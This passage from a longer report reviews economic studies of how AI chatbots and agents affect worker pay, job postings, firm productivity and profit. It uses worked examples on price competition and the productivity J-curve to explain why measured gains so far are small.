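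In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3% and ruled out effects on pay and hours larger than 1%. The 2026 version leaves a wider range of possible effects, and its data still end in December 2024. If employers had passed on a third of a 3% time saving as higher pay, pay would have risen by 1%, which is too small an effect for the newer estimates to rule out.

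The study also can't show whether employers made money. Its financial data on companies stop in 2022, so it does not measure sales or profit after ChatGPT's release. If employees produced 3% more in the same hours for the same pay, their employer would keep the whole gain, and it would not appear in the payroll records.

Among Danish chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh, by contrast, concluded that Korean workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. The Danish workers answered a direct question, and some may have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks.

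Some of the other work exists only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking quality or compliance. Even 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. An employer that counts only the minutes saved by users would miss this extra work.

Use has grown since then. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that, in a European Central Bank survey in 11 euro area countries, the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, and the median user reported saving three hours a week. The bank's text in Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe* puts this at about 7.7% of working time and adds that a small number of users reported very large savings. The savings are again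 people's own estimates, but a new comparison with payrolls might show effects that were too small to see in 2024.

### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, so the study relies less than the consultancies' surveys of returns on organisations with something to sell.

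Although 69% of the companies used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees. The researchers gave each answer a numerical value, such as 2.5% for a gain of less than 5%, and calculated an average productivity gain of 0.29%. This figure is rough because an executive whose company had gained half a percent might well have answered "no impact".

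The result looks bleaker than McKinsey's, where 37% of respondents attributed some profit to AI, probably in part because this survey includes many small companies. The German sample, for instance, is open to companies with a single employee.

The executives expected more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
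| Employment | −0.7% |

American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3%. But 60% of all executives expected none, so the average depends on a minority who expected large gains. In Britain, the expected cut in employment had grown from 0.8% to 1.4% since early 2025, when the researchers had asked the same questions. British companies that expected cuts planned to make about two-thirds of them by hiring fewer people. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their own companies by 0.5%.

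Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives in these panels have forecast their own sales and employment well in the past. That is a reason to take them seriously, but the earlier forecasts looked one year ahead and mostly concerned ordinary business. The executives now expect almost five times the gain they have seen so far.

### Exposure to agents and job postings

In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect of agents in particular. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's token use. They counted tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to an outside tool, and calculated the weekly growth rate of these tokens.

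The researchers then measured how each listed American company's share price moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. A company is highly exposed if its shares tend to rise more than expected from the market's movements in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Finally, they compared each company's exposure with its later job postings, using 34.8 million advertisements from 1,784 companies.

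Companies with exposure to AI agents one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict lower growth once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

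They also found that in the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, companies whose exposure before the release was one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job postings. That is about 16 fewer postings a month for a company with the sample's average of 334. The fall was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not decline. The same measure of exposure had no significant link with growth in postings before the release.

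Exposure reflects investors' judgement, and a highly exposed company may not use agents at all. As a check, Borri and colleagues searched companies' reports to the American stock market regulator for mentions of AI agents. A company one standard deviation more exposed was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention them in the next six months; the average likelihood was 5.5%. Exposure is therefore related to interest in agents, but most highly exposed companies didn't mention them. Other news that moved the same shares in those weeks could also have affected hiring.

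Fewer job postings would be consistent with companies turning saved time into money by leaving vacancies unfilled. But a company also advertises less when fewer people resign, and the study doesn't measure wage bills or profit.

In the Danish records, employment of young workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the two cover different technology. Agentic tokens made up 0.3% of OpenRouter's total in January 2025, just after the Danish data end, and 77% in September 2026.

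### Studies that link AI to productivity

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. Companies that invested more in AI, measured by the share of their employees with AI skills, had faster productivity growth in recent years, though not over the previous decade. ITIF, an American technology think tank, puts the effect at 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, or about one point a year, for companies whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster.

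Babina and colleagues attribute the gain to "organization capital", a company's own knowledge of how to produce efficiently. They found the gain only where AI specialists did work that builds such knowledge, which agrees with the view that companies have to change how they work around AI. But the measure includes specialists in older kinds of machine learning, so the gain may have little to do with agents. Companies that are already doing well can also afford to hire more specialists, so the hiring may not have caused the gain.

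Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to rule out the possibility that firms adopt AI because they are already successful. Using data on more than 12,000 European and American firms, they assigned each European firm the rate of AI use among similar American firms, which the European firm's own success could not have caused, rather than comparing European firms that chose AI with those that did not. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment, with most of the gain at medium-sized and large firms. The estimate is too high if the industries where American firms use the most AI were growing faster in Europe for some other reason.

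Other studies found weaker evidence of gains. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) matched firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and found average gains that were small, delayed and short-lived. The gains were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for purposes such as marketing and business administration. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee.

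Higher productivity also does not guarantee higher profit. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found that companies with more AI products had higher output per worker, but the link between AI products and profit margins disappeared under a different statistical method. These companies sell AI, so the result applies only loosely to buyers of agents.

Output per hour across the American economy has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the economist Chad Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small when the acceleration began. Industries that use more AI have tended to speed up more, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

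### Light use and blurred measurement

The simplest explanation for the small effects is that people still use AI for only a small part of the week. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week and American employees for about 1.8. Someone who works 20% faster for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week produces only 0.9% more. An article from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, also describes company adoption of AI as "broad but shallow", with low spending per employee.

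Light use doesn't fully explain the lack of gains, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay even among daily users. It also can't explain poor results at a company like Uber, where employees used coding agents heavily.

The way AI use is measured can also hide gains. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, notes that 7% of American firms say they use AI when asked about producing goods or services, but 17% do when asked about any business function. If AI raises productivity by 5% at one in five of the firms counted as AI users and does nothing at the rest, the average measured effect will be 1%.

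Castellacci's review concludes that the productivity effects found so far are positive on average but limited. He argues that researchers should study each application separately, since one firm may have several with very different results. If a company's customer service agent earns $500,000 after costs and its coding agents lose $400,000, its accounts show a gain of only $100,000. Separate figures would let the company see which application loses money and fix or close it.

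### Who keeps the gains

A company can become more efficient without becoming more profitable if competition forces it to lower its prices. Suppose a firm processes invoices for other businesses at $10 each. An employee costs $80,000 a year and handles 10,000 invoices. With an agent, the employee handles 12,500. Competitors buy the same agent, and the price falls to $8, so the employee's work still brings in $100,000 a year.

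| Per employee | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Labour cost | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit before the cost of the agent | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The employee handles 25% more invoices, but revenue and profit per employee are the same as before, and customers get the whole gain. A study of revenue per employee, like the one on the S&P 500, would find no improvement. After paying for the agent, the firm would be worse off than before. Without the agent, though, it would make no profit, because it would charge $8 for an invoice that costs $8 to process.

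If the firm is the only one with an agent, it can keep the price at $10 and earn much more. That advantage lasts only until competitors catch up, so early gains may overstate what a company will earn later. Syverson points out that even a monopoly would normally lower its price somewhat when its costs fall.

The agent's supplier also takes a share of the saving. In this example, the agent reduces the labour cost of an invoice from $8 to $6.40. If the agent costs $0.80 per invoice, half of the $1.60 saving goes to the supplier.

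Workers may keep some of the gain, as higher pay or easier work. The Danish records show no rise in pay due to chatbots, although Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs more pleasant. Aldasoro and colleagues report that workers at European firms using AI earn higher wages, but the Danish study showed that such a pay gap can exist before the technology arrives.

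### The productivity J-curve

The gains may also come later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for years, but productivity was growing slowly. Between 1995 and 2004, American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice the rate of the 2010s.

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Many factories at first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

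Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's productivity J-curve explains how such a delay affects the statistics. Accountants record a company's spending on a new office building as an asset, but they usually record its spending on training staff and redesigning their work only as an expense. The company therefore seems to produce less than it does.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $200,000 of output a year. For two years, the company takes some of them off their normal work to reorganise it around AI agents. The last column counts the new way of working as an asset, valued at the output the company gave up to create it.

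| Year | Employees reorganising | Recorded output | Recorded output per employee | Output including the new asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $20.0 million | $200,000 | $20.0 million |
| 1 | 10 | $18.0 million | $180,000 | $20.0 million |
| 2 | 5 | $19.0 million | $190,000 | $20.0 million |
| 3 | 0 | $21.2 million | $212,000 | $21.2 million |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% in the first year and ends up 6% above where it started, tracing a J on a graph. In the third year, the records overstate productivity because they leave out a $3 million asset that produces part of the extra output. If that asset lasts ten years and the company needs a 10% yearly return on it, the asset costs $600,000 a year, or half of the $1.2 million in extra output.

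The early cost is real, even if the statistics describe it inaccurately. The company gives up $3 million in two years and recovers it halfway through the fifth year, not counting interest or what it pays for the agents.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied American manufacturers using census data for 2017 and 2021. Productivity at first fell significantly among those that used industrial AI, but early adopters later grew faster on average. That later growth applies to companies that got through the initial dip, so a manager deciding whether to invest also has to consider those that did not.

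### What would count against the J-curve

The last column of the table assumes that the new way of working is worth what it cost. If the reorganisation fails, the records for the first two years look the same, but the $3 million is lost. Anyone who has spent money on AI without results can therefore claim to be in the dip.

Syverson, who helped develop the theory, writes that the statistics may have understated productivity for well over a decade with earlier technologies. He also says that if measured growth stays slow while companies adopt AI widely, that does not show that AI has no effect. A reader of his essay argued that the factories David studied gained nothing until they had completely replaced the old system. If AI works the same way, even a lack of gradual progress would prove little.

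Data could still contradict the theory, because the dip can be only as large as the hidden investment. If a company spends 0.5% of its output on training and reorganisation, and this work is worth what it cost, the records understate output by about 0.5%, which is too little to conceal a 5% gain. Companies that have bought little more than subscriptions therefore can't use the J-curve to explain away poor results.

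If the theory is right, companies that reorganise more should also have a deeper dip in productivity and a larger gain afterwards. The theory would be weakened if companies that reorganised heavily in 2024 and 2025, then stopped spending on reorganisation, were no more productive by 2030 than similar companies that had not reorganised. Siedschlag and Duran found that early gains faded on average. This would also count against the theory if larger studies found the same pattern at companies that had invested in new ways of working.

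Most of the executives reported no effect on productivity, and those who reported an effect described gains more often than losses, which does not look much like a dip. Light use is the simpler explanation, though early gains may instead have offset the productivity lost to reorganising.

A company can test the theory on itself by writing down in advance when the dip should end. In the example, recorded output per employee should pass $200,000 in the third year. If it is still below that in the fifth year, and nothing else has reduced sales, managers should treat the $3 million as lost.
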